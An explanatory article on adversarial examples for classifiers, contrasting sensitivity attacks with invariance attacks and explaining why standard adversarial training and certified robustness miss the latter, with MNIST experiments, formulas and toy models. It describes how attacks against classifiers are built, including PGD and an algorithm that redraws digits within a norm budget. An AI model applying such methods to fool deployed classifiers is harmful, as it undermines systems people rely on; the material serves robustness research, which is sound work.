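# Why adversarial training does not stop invariance attacks, and training objectives that address both kinds of attack

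## What are sensitivity attacks and invariance attacks?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has built to make a classifier return the wrong label. Most research deals with sensitivity attacks, in which an attacker makes a change that doesn't affect how people would label the input, but the classifier returns a different label. For example, the attacker might slightly alter the pixels of a photograph so that people still see the same object. In an invariance attack, the attacker changes the input enough that people would give it a different label, but the classifier still returns the old one. The standard defence, adversarial training, targets only sensitivity attacks and can make a classifier more vulnerable to invariance attacks.

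### Images, labels and distances

Most direct tests of invariance attacks use MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a greyscale square of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier f takes such a list, x, and returns a digit. If the classifier is a neural network, it computes a score, called a logit, for each of the ten digits and returns the digit with the highest score.

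Judging whether an answer is wrong requires knowing the true label. The data set provides one for every original image, but not for images an attacker has altered. The theory therefore assumes a label oracle, O, which gives the true label of any input. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) also let the oracle return ⊥, meaning "garbage", for images that show no digit. In practice, the oracle is a group of people. Tramèr and colleagues recruited 40 of them and counted a label as changed only when at least 70% agreed on the same new digit. For 98 of 100 unaltered test images, all the evaluators who saw the image gave the same answer.

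Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, and this size is separate from the change's meaning. Three norms are common in this literature, and which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm used.

| Norm | What it measures | 20 pixels go from black to white | All 784 pixels shift by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of pixels that change | 20 | 784 |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line distance: square root of the summed squared changes | about 4.5 | 8.4 |
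| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any single pixel | 1 | 0.3 |

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that a model is trained or tested against, and the norm ball around x is the set of all inputs within ε of x. On MNIST the usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3. The natural ceiling is 0.5, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than that can turn any image a uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

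### The two definitions

Both definitions start from an input x that the classifier gets right, so that f(x) = O(x). A sensitivity attack with budget ε produces an input x* for which:

- f(x*) ≠ f(x): the classifier's answer changes;
- O(x*) = O(x): the true label does not;
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε: the change is within budget.

An invariance attack with budget ε produces an input x* for which:

- f(x*) = f(x): the classifier's answer stays the same;
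- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) ≠ ⊥: the true label changes to another proper label;
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε: the change is within budget.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the invariance attack with an MNIST "3". Changing 20 of its 784 pixels makes people see a "5", but an excessively invariant classifier labels both images "3". The altered image lies inside an ℓ0 ball of a size that robustness papers typically report. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) illustrate the sensitivity attack in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* with a "3" covered in faint noise, which people still call a "3" but the classifier calls a "5".

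Rauter and colleagues' definition of a sensitivity attack, given above, includes the second condition, that the true label does not change. Tramèr and colleagues leave this condition out of their formal definition and treat it as an assumption of the usual practice, in which the budget ε is meant to be too small for any change within it to alter the true label. If the assumption holds, invariance attacks exist only at budgets larger than ε. If it does not, some inputs within the ε-ball have a new true label, and a classifier that changes its answer on them may be correct.

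*Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy example to show why a classifier can be vulnerable to both attacks at once. Each input has three coordinates. The oracle, which gives the true label, uses the first and second, while the classifier uses the first and third and still fits all its training data perfectly. Moving an input along the third coordinate changes the classifier's answer but not the true label, so this is a sensitivity attack on an unnecessary feature. An invariance attack moves the input along the second coordinate, a feature the classifier is missing, so the true label changes and the classifier's answer stays the same. Neither fault shows up in the training accuracy, and fixing one does not fix the other.

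A classifier can resist every sensitivity attack without having learned anything. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. No sensitivity attack on it can succeed because its output never changes, but for the same reason, any change to an input that changes its true label is a successful invariance attack.

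### Why the definition acquired a budget

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) gave the first definition of an invariance attack. Under this definition, two inputs with different true labels must produce the same result at some chosen stage of the network, which can be the values in an internal layer, the logits, or the final label. The definition has no budget, so the two inputs can be any distance apart. Matching the logits is a strict requirement. The paper demonstrated the attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with visibly different pictures for which a network returned exactly the same 1,000 probabilities.

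The same definition is too easy to satisfy when applied to the final label. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, without a limit on the size of the change, one can "attack" a correctly classified "8" by finding any other digit in the test set that the classifier mislabels as an "8". This is an ordinary test error, not an altered input. Because they were interested only in final labels, they required x* to lie within ε of x. In the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, the formal definition is unbounded, but the attacks stay inside the norm ball.

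Findings under one definition do not carry over to the other and can point in opposite directions. Tramèr and colleagues mention earlier work by Engstrom and others, who found that two inputs with different true labels and nearly equal logits are difficult to find in networks hardened against sensitivity attacks. By the unbounded, logit-level definition, such networks look less invariant than ordinary ones. The bounded definition concerns whether a network's final label stays the same after a small change that should alter it. From here on, "invariance attack" means the bounded kind unless a passage says otherwise.

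### One mistake, two descriptions

An image that people call a "5" and the classifier calls a "3" can come from either a sensitivity attack or an invariance attack, depending on the image the attacker started with. In a sensitivity attack, the attacker started with a correctly classified "5" and changed the classifier's answer without changing the true label. If the attacker started with a correctly classified "3" and changed the true label while the classifier's answer stayed the same, it is an invariance attack. In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues treat the starting image as the key difference between the two attacks.

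Tang and colleagues argue that this does not make either concept redundant, because redescribing the mistake requires a second starting image, which the attacker was never given. The budget strengthens their argument, because a sensitivity test looks for changes in the classifier's answer only near known test images. If the mislabelled "5" is close to a "3" in the test set but far from every "5", the test will miss it. The classifier's answer is constant around the "3", which the test records as a success, and no "5" in the test set is close enough for a search starting there to reach the mistake.

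### A note on names

Papers use different names for these attacks. Sensitivity attacks are also called perturbation-based, over-sensitive, fickle or Type II attacks, and invariance attacks are also called over-stable, obstinate or Type I attacks. "Fickle" and "obstinate" come from *Balanced Adversarial Training* by Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), who work with text and replace the norm ball with lists of permitted synonyms and antonyms. One of their obstinate examples changes "difference" to "sameness" in one of a pair of questions about analog and digital systems, and the model still rates the two questions as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence. The Type I and Type II names come from Tang and colleagues and follow the statistical terms, since failing to recognise a real "3" is a false negative, or Type II error, and accepting an "8" as a "3" is a false positive, or Type I error. *Did the Model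 Understand the Question?* (2018) uses "overstability" for question-answering networks whose answers stay the same after edits that change the meaning.

The terms "Oracle-Invariant" and "Oracle-Sensitive" are easy to confuse with the names of the attacks. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, use them to sort the images in a norm ball by human label, regardless of what any model predicts. An Oracle-Invariant image keeps its true label, and an Oracle-Sensitive image loses it. Sensitivity attacks therefore use Oracle-Invariant images, and invariance attacks use Oracle-Sensitive ones.

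### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, so as to make a loss L small on average over the training data. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry and colleagues insert an attacker between the data and the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

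Here (x, y) is an image with its label, drawn from the data distribution D, and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximization finds the change within the budget that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization finds the parameters that keep this worst-case loss small. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same min-max problem as the common form of recent methods.

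Finding the inner maximum exactly is too expensive for networks of any useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point in the norm ball and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the loss. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has changed by more than the budget ε back to the edge of the ball. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so without the projection a pixel could move by up to 0.4 and exceed the budget.

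The outer step is ordinary training, with the perturbed image in place of the original. The optimiser computes how the loss on that image depends on θ and adjusts θ to reduce the loss. The search then starts again, because an attack found against the old parameters may not work against the new ones.

Adversarial training does well against the attacks it was designed for. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network correctly labelled 98.8% of unaltered test images and 89.3% of images under the strongest attack they tried. That attack took 100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points. With ordinary training, the same architecture's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a far weaker, single-step attack.

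The formula uses y, the label of the original image, at every point in the ball. It has no term for O(x + δ), the true label of the perturbed image on which the network trains. The two labels are the same when the perturbation budget is small. But if the ball around a "3" is large enough to contain a "5", the objective trains the network to classify that "5" as a "3".

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training that applies the true label only to the unaltered image. TRADES adds a penalty on the largest gap between the network's output for that image and its output anywhere else in the ball. The penalty does not use the label, and it is zero when the output is constant across the ball.

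Certified training minimises a computed upper bound on the loss over the whole ball, instead of searching for the worst change as PGD does. PGD may miss that change and so underestimate the danger, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. After certified training, one can prove for many inputs that no change within the budget alters the model's answer.

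### Robust accuracy and oracle accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs on which the model still gives the original label, while oracle accuracy is the share on which it gives the label that people assign to the altered input. The two scores are the same when the attack doesn't change the true label. But if a classifier answers "5" on the "3" that has become a "5", its answer counts as wrong for robust accuracy and correct for oracle accuracy.

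Even a model with a mathematical guarantee of robustness can match the original labels far more often than it matches human labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified MNIST classifier with a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% on the test set, for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically generated images within that limit, each an attempted invariance attack, the classifier matched the original labels 96% of the time and the human labels 63% of the time. The proof was still valid because it covered only the original labels, which people no longer gave to many of the altered images.

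Even the 63% is generous, because the 100 images include failed attempts that did not change what people saw, and a model scores well on those by keeping its original answer. In most of their other comparisons, Tramèr and colleagues count only the images whose human label changed, which gives the same model a lower score. Rauter and colleagues also score against human labels but call the result "inv-robustness", so readers can't tell from the word "robustness" alone which of the two labels a paper treats as correct.

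## Why does standard adversarial training miss invariance attacks?

Adversarial training gives every perturbed image in the norm ball the original image's label. Where the true label changes within the ball, this rewards the network for keeping its old answer, which makes invariance attacks easier. Even when the true label stays the same throughout the ball, the perturbed images include no small change that should alter the answer, so the network can't learn from them when to change it.

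### What counts as a mistake

Tramèr and colleagues write the goal of this kind of training as a low robust error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\right]$$

This has the same form as the adversarial training objective, with a count of errors in place of the loss L. The term 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so an image counts as an error if the classifier's answer differs from y anywhere in the ball.

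Suppose the classifier gets x right, and x* is another point in the ball. Robust error and the true labels then compare as follows:

| True label at x* | Classifier's answer at x* | By robust error | By the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at x | Same as at x | Correct | Correct |
| Same as at x | Different | Mistake | Mistake (sensitivity attack) |
| New label | Same as at x | Correct | Mistake (invariance attack) |
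| New label | The new label | Mistake | Correct |

Searching for the perturbation with the highest loss can make the problem worse. If the ball around a "3" contains a "5", a network that recognises the "5" has a high loss on that image, because the training label is still "3". PGD may well select that image, and the next update then pushes the network away from the correct answer.

All this depends on the true label changing inside the ball, which the method assumes won't happen. Mądry and colleagues chose the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images, and they named better notions of similarity as an important direction for future work. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the assumption that the label stays fixed a "subtle underlying assumption" of the classical formulation. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial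 Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) says it underlies most practical approaches to robustness in computer vision. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes the min-max objective as enforcing "prediction consistency" over an ℓ∞ ball, and the objective does this even when the true label changes within the ball.

Even where the assumption holds, resistance to sensitivity attacks gives no protection against invariance attacks at larger distances. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues explains this for a linear classifier, which computes its scores by multiplying the input by a matrix A. The largest singular value of A is the most that A can magnify a change in the input, and keeping it small protects against sensitivity attacks. Vulnerability to invariance attacks depends on the smallest singular value and on the null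 space, the set of input changes that leave the scores unchanged. For a general matrix, neither is related to the largest singular value, so reducing that value doesn't necessarily shrink the null space.

In the same paper, Jacobsen and colleagues build a classifier that ignores part of its input. Each input has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres with a common centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier identifies the sphere by measuring the distance from the centre, but it uses only 490 of the coordinates. It still scores nearly 100% on test data. To attack a point on the inner sphere, Jacobsen and colleagues leave those 490 coordinates alone and increase the other 10 until the point lies on the outer sphere. The classifier still labels it "inner". Sensitivity attacks that keep a point on the inner sphere all fail, so a sensitivity test on inner-sphere points would not reveal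 the flaw. The flaw does allow sensitivity attacks on outer-sphere points, but a test set with few of those points could miss it.

### Constant in the ball and exact in the ball

Learning theorists have names for the two ways of scoring a classifier in the table above. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls them constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball robustness. With B(x) for the norm ball around x, the corresponding risks are:

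$$R^{C}(f) = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big(\exists z\in B(x):\ f(z)\neq O(x)\big)$$

$$R^{E}(f) = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big(\exists z\in B(x):\ f(z)\neq O(z)\big)$$

Adversarial training targets the constant-in-the-ball risk, R^C, which compares the model's answer at every point in the ball with the true label at the centre. The exact-in-the-ball risk, R^E, instead uses the true label at each point.

Suppose training reduces R^C to zero. The classifier then gives the label O(x) throughout the ball around almost every x. If it still makes a mistake at some z in that ball, the true label at z must differ from O(x), which makes z an invariance attack. The only mistakes left inside these balls are therefore invariance attacks, which R^C does not measure.

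The two risks can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. In a toy example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches between negative and positive every ε, so every input is within ε of an input with the opposite label. A perfect classifier has to change its prediction within ε of every input, so its R^C is 1, the worst possible. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the inputs but never changes its prediction, so its R^C is 1/2. The perfect classifier has an R^E of 0, while the always-positive classifier has an R^E of 1. In this example, the TRADES solution approaches the always-positive classifier when the robustness penalty has a large enough weight.

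This can happen with labels that are much less contrived. Gourdeau considers strings of random bits and rules of the form "positive if certain bits are all 1", with an attacker who may flip one bit. If the rule uses three bits, one string in eight is positive, and three in eight are one flip away from positive. One flip can change the true rule's answer on any of these strings, which make up half the total, so its R^C is 1/2. A classifier that always answers "negative" has an R^C of 1/8. Once the attacker's budget covers every possible string, a constant classifier has the lowest R^C, even though the true rule has the lowest R^E at any budget.

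Despite these results, R^C is used because computing it at x takes only the classifier and the label of x, which the data set supplies, as *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) explains. That paper still prefers R^E, because a perfect classifier can have a positive R^C. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) works mainly with R^C, which it calls the "corrupted-instance" loss, rather than R^E, which it calls the "error-region" loss, because the true class of a perturbed input is usually unavailable.

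Replacing y in the training objective with O(x + δ), the true label of the perturbed image, would require many human judgements. Mądry and colleagues' search takes 40 steps per image on MNIST, so labelling the image at every step would take 2.4 million judgements for one pass through the 60,000 training images. The next pass would need new judgements, because the perturbations change with the network. Learning guarantees are also harder to obtain for R^E.

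The choice matters less when the classes are far apart. According to *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), R^C may suit problems with a strong margin between classes, and R^E may suit those with much of the data near the boundary. Gourdeau contrasts CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where a boat is a long way from a dog, with MNIST, where a few strokes turn a "3" into an "8". The usual assumption is therefore doubtful on MNIST, where adversarial training has had its greatest success.

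Some researchers have tried to make the standard measure less strict. Vilucchio and colleagues count only the perturbations that leave the true score unchanged, which they call consistent attacks. Their result is easy to state for linear classifiers and the ℓ2 norm. If ŵ is the classifier's weight vector, some perturbation within ε can flip its answer when

$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat{w}\|_2 \ge |\langle \hat{w}, x\rangle|$$

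For a consistent attack, the condition is

$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat{w}_{\perp}\|_2 \ge |\langle \hat{w}, x\rangle|$$

where ŵ⊥ is the part of ŵ at right angles to the true weights. A classifier that has learned the true direction has ŵ⊥ = 0, so no consistent attack on it exists except for inputs exactly on its boundary. The standard robust error still counts every input within ε of the boundary as a failure. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) relaxes the standard measure in a related way, requiring a constant answer only where an ideal classifier would give one. Both proposals stop penalising correct changes of answer. Neither adds a penalty for failing to change.

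### Why no budget is right

One might hope to avoid the problem by choosing ε carefully. Tramèr and colleagues define the largest safe value for each image as the size of the smallest change that gives it a new proper label:

$$\varepsilon^{*}(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

If ε is below ε*(x), the ball around x contains no image from another class, so giving the same answer throughout the ball is correct for every image in it that still has a label. For this to hold across the whole data set, a single ε would have to be below the smallest ε*(x). That may be much too small for most images, since Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

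Setting a separate budget for each image doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the true label of x changes at distance 0.3 in one direction, while a change of size 0.5 in another direction is harmless. The budget must be below 0.3 to exclude the label change, but then it doesn't cover the harmless change, so a sensitivity attack may still succeed there. A budget of 0.5 covers the harmless change but also requires the network to keep its old answer at distance 0.3 in the first direction, where that answer is wrong, and a budget of 0.4 has both problems.

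Standard adversarial training misses invariance attacks because of the distance it uses to limit perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same true label are closer to x than any input with a different one. The distance is misaligned if even one label-changing edit is no larger than a label-preserving edit to the same input. The ℓ0 norm is clearly misaligned on MNIST, where changing 20 pixels can turn a "3" into a "5", while faint noise on all 784 pixels leaves it a "3".

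Photographs show the same mismatch. Jacobsen and colleagues altered an ImageNet picture labelled "tennis ball" in two ways. Replacing the ball with a strawberry had an ℓ2 size of 23.2, smaller than the 24.3 of an almost invisible perturbation. They concede that the case is ambiguous, because the picture contains two objects. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) consider two changes of equal ℓ∞ size to a photograph of a rose hip. One leaves the rose hip recognisable, and the other produces a different class. A model that keeps its original answer throughout an ℓ∞ ball containing both changes is wrong about the second, but a ball small enough to exclude the second also excludes the harmless one. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues conclude that perfect robust accuracy under such norms may be neither achievable nor desirable,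 because it measures whether answers are stable rather than whether they are correct.

### Could a better distance solve the problem?

An aligned distance would give each image a budget that covers every harmless change and no harmful one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle on every input, by showing how to derive either one from the other.

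Suppose we have an aligned distance and store one labelled example of each class, which for MNIST means ten images. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new image the label of the closest stored example. If the new image is really a "3", alignment guarantees that the stored "3" is the closest, because it is the only stored example with the same true label. The same reasoning applies to every digit, however strangely drawn, so the classifier never makes a mistake.

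Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance. Let the distance between two inputs be 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Because the classifier's labels are always correct, this distance is aligned, and a ball around x with a radius between 0 and 1 contains exactly the inputs that share x's true label. Adversarial training on such balls would require the correct answer everywhere, but anyone who could build them would already have the classifier that training was meant to produce.

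Although the lemma shows there is no easy way to get a perfect distance, a distance could still be right often enough to be useful, and Muthukumar and colleagues try to build one. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. To measure the threat of a change, they project it onto each unsafe direction, divide by the distance to the class boundary in that direction, and take the largest result. Any change with a threat below 1 doesn't change the true label, and harmless changes can have a low threat even when their norm is large.

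Computing this measure exactly requires knowing where every class ends, which is the difficulty the lemma describes, so Muthukumar and colleagues approximate it from labelled data. In their ImageNet experiments, the unsafe directions run from an image towards 50 representative training images from each of the other classes, and the class boundary is assumed to lie halfway to each of those images. The halfway point is a heuristic, so the approximate measure may not match the true labels.

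Another approach is to train a neural network to judge similarity as people do. Muthukumar and colleagues note that all such networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The lemma gives a reason to expect this, because a learned distance without such errors would amount to a perfect classifier.

### How an over-robust model can still score well

The robust MNIST classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested all had 99% clean accuracy, which is surprising if adversarial training teaches a network wrong answers. They call a model over-robust if it resists changes larger than ε*(x), and ask how such a model can fit its training data and still do well on test data.

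A model can fit the training data when the balls around differently labelled images don't overlap, because no point then needs two labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that the two closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Balls around them therefore stay separate for any budget up to about 0.368, which includes the usual 0.3. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is 0.212.

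Yang and colleagues prove that whenever classes are separated in this way, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their classifier assigns an input to the class with the nearest member. If any two differently labelled inputs are at least 2r apart, it labels all of them correctly and keeps the same label within a ball of radius r around each. But "robust" here means that the label is constant within the ball, and the separation was measured between images in the data set, so it does not show what people see in the images between them. A "3" that an attacker has redrawn as a "5" can be within 0.3 of the original even though no "5" in the data set is that close.

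MNIST contains only a narrow range of the images that people can read as digits. Its digits are centred and upright, and nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of the data set might contain none of their invariance attacks.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that exploits this narrowness. It turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black, then passes the result to a neural network. This lowers accuracy on MNIST only slightly and makes the classifier highly robust in the ℓ∞ norm, because raising a black pixel to 0.4 does not change the network's input. But a person can easily see a stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.4. Two images that people read as a "1" and a "4" can become identical after this step, and the classifier must then give them the same label.

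Good performance on test data needs a further explanation, since the model wasn't trained on those images. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the data must contain overly robust features, which predict the label even under large perturbations but don't define the true label. One of their examples is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this number predicts "8" fairly well, even under ℓ∞ noise of 0.4, though it is presumably a poor guide to whether a drawing in general shows an "8".

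They study the effect in a simple mathematical model. A hidden variable z is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and an input has d + 2 features:

- x₁ = z/2. The oracle's label is the sign of x₁, so this feature alone defines the true label.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The number k controls how closely the other features follow the true label. In the real world, k is large. If it is 100, x₂ matches the true label only 50.5% of the time. The people who compile data sets leave out unusual cases, which the model represents by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. In the modeled data set, a small fraction of the inputs also have the wrong label.

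With α = 0.05, x₂ matches the oracle with probability (1 + 1/1.05)/2, so a classifier that returns the sign of x₂ is about 97.6% accurate on the data set. It is also robust to ℓ∞ noise of 0.99, since x₂ is always −1 or +1 and noise of that size can't change its sign. But x₁ is always −0.5 or +0.5, so a change just above 0.5 can flip the true label. Moving x₁ from 0.5 to −0.01 and leaving x₂ alone is an invariance attack, because it changes the true label but not the classifier's output.

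Ignoring the labelling mistakes, the rule based on x₂ and the true rule score as follows against the worst change within each budget:

| Rule | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 | Oracle accuracy at ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ (the true rule) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.99, the sign of x₂ would score 97.6% in adversarial training and the true rule would score 0%, so training would favour the wrong rule. A test on held-out data from the same source would show the same margin, so neither training nor testing would reveal the error.

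The remaining features are there to explain sensitivity attacks. Each is almost useless alone, but together they carry some information, and a classifier that relies on all of them is easy to attack. If d is 10,000, their means differ by only 0.02 between the two classes, so shifting every feature by 0.02 makes them look like the other class. Tramèr and colleagues also claim that the most accurate classifier on the data set relies on these features. This doesn't follow from their model, in which x₁ already determines the true label and the labelling mistakes are random, so no rule can be more accurate than the sign of x₁. The claim is more plausible in a variant they mention, where x₁ is hard for some classifiers to learn. The result about x₂ doesn't depend on this claim.

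### Small budgets and internal layers

Under this argument, adversarial training does harm only when the budget exceeds ε*(x) for some images. In the model above, the true rule still has the higher robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4, so adversarial training would not favor x₂. But Tramèr and colleagues found extra vulnerability to invariance attacks in real networks even after training with ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1. The argument alone doesn't explain that result. Another factor may be that networks trained to give a constant answer inside the ball tend to keep giving it beyond the ball.

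Tramèr and colleagues say that their argument also applies only to the final label, not to the network's internal layers. A network might label both the original "3" and the altered "5" as "3" while its internal layers still represent them differently. Ordinary training can also cause excessive invariance, because the cross-entropy loss it uses can leave a network ignoring information that defines the class.

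## What did the experiments on handwritten digits show?

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST test images so that people gave many of them a new label, then checked whether classifiers changed their answers too. When the changes were small in the ℓ0 norm, an undefended network gave the new label 80% of the time, while networks with defences against sensitivity attacks did so 27% to 58% of the time. Networks trained with larger perturbation budgets did worse, and a network with a mathematical proof of robustness was right on only 12% of one set of images. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues is an earlier version of the same study, and some of its numbers differ in ways that affect how much can be concluded from the results.

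### Why they used MNIST

Jacobsen and colleagues concede that MNIST is usually a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. Its images are so uniform that a defence can succeed on them for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. They used it because it was the only data set on which researchers considered norm-bounded robustness close to solved. If a defence based on norm balls works for any vision task, it should work for MNIST.

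Handwritten digits were also a practical choice because the attack searches for images that are close together pixel by pixel. That makes sense for centred digits on a black background but not for most photographs.

Sensitivity attacks had already led others to doubt that MNIST was solved. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues by changing as few pixels as possible. Four pixels were enough for the median test image, compared with nine for an undefended network, so training in the ℓ∞ norm had made the network easier to attack in the ℓ0 norm.

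### How the attack works

The attack never consults the classifier. It starts from a test image x with label y and searches the training set for the most similar image of a different digit. Before comparing two images, it tries to align them by rotating the training image by up to 20 degrees, shifting it by up to 6 pixels, shearing it by up to 20% and resizing it by up to 50%. If t is one of these transformations, the search finds

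$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{t,\;(x',y'):\,y'\neq y} \|t(x') - x\|$$

The attack assumes that a slightly rotated or shifted "3" is still a "3", so x̂ should be a recognisable digit of another class. Replacing x with x̂ would change more pixels than necessary, so the attack takes another step, which depends on the norm.

The ℓ0 attack is meant to copy only the pixels that turn one digit into the other. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with an "8" whose nearest neighbour, after alignment, is a "3". The attack marks every pixel that differs by more than 0.5 between the two images and groups the marked pixels by spectral clustering. This gives three groups in the example, of which only one matters for turning the "8" into a "3". The other two are superficial differences between the drawings. The attack then builds a candidate image for each possible subset of the groups, which makes eight candidates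 in the example. A generative network trained on digits estimates how likely each candidate is as an image of the new class, so no person has to choose among them. This selection halves the number of changed pixels on average. The final images differ from the originals in an average of 25.9 of 784 pixels, and each takes several minutes to make.

For ℓ∞, the attack may change every pixel but none by more than ε. It therefore moves each pixel as far towards x̂ as the budget allows:

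$$x^{*}_i = x_i + \mathrm{clip}(\hat{x}_i - x_i,\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon)$$

The clip function replaces any value above ε with ε and any value below −ε with −ε. The search also uses only pairs of digits that had given convincing results, so a "1" always becomes a "7" or a "4".

Raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 makes a large difference to what people see. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel can brighten only to 0.3 and a white pixel can darken only to 0.7, so new strokes are faint and old ones are still bright. With a budget of 0.4, the two values are 0.4 and 0.6, so an added stroke is nearly as bright as an erased one.

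The attack does not use the classifier, so every model in the comparison is tested on the same images. This also makes the attack fairly weak, because an attacker who could test candidate images on a particular network could keep the ones that fooled it.

### What people saw

The attack is designed to give an image a new label, but it includes no check that people will agree with that label. Rauter and colleagues later found the algorithm's labels unreliable and replaced them with human ones. Tramèr and colleagues had 40 evaluators each label a mixture of digits, half of them unaltered. The 2019 version had 200 altered images. If the judgements were spread evenly, each altered image would get about ten, so seven people would have to agree on a new label to meet the 70% rule.

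In addition to the automated images, the study included some that a person had altered in a pixel editor while keeping within the budget. The evaluators changed their labels at these rates:

| Altered images | Share with a new human label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, hand-made | 88% |

The automated attack produced 100 images for each norm and budget. With a budget of 0.4, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 88% for changes made by hand. A person can therefore turn most MNIST digits into a different digit without changing any pixel by more than 0.4, even when the algorithm can't.

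The 55% figure is uncertain because the counts behind it don't add up. Tramèr and colleagues report that, of 100 ℓ0 images, 55 met the 70% rule, 34 kept their old label and 18 had no agreement among people, which makes 107. The 2019 text gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. It also reports that, when testing the models, Jacobsen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the most common human answer was a new label, even without 70% agreement. The 55 probably comes from this looser rule.

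The same thing seems to have happened with the ℓ∞ images at 0.3. In the 2019 text, 14 of them met the 70% rule and 74 kept their old label, but the table gives a success rate of 21%. If the looser rule explains the difference, fewer than 70% of evaluators agreed on the new digit for seven of the 21 "successful" images. A classifier that kept the old label on one of those seven made a less clear mistake than if it had done so on an image that had obviously changed.

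### How the defended models compared

The scores in this comparison cover only the images whose human label changed, so a model that always keeps its original answer scores 0%.

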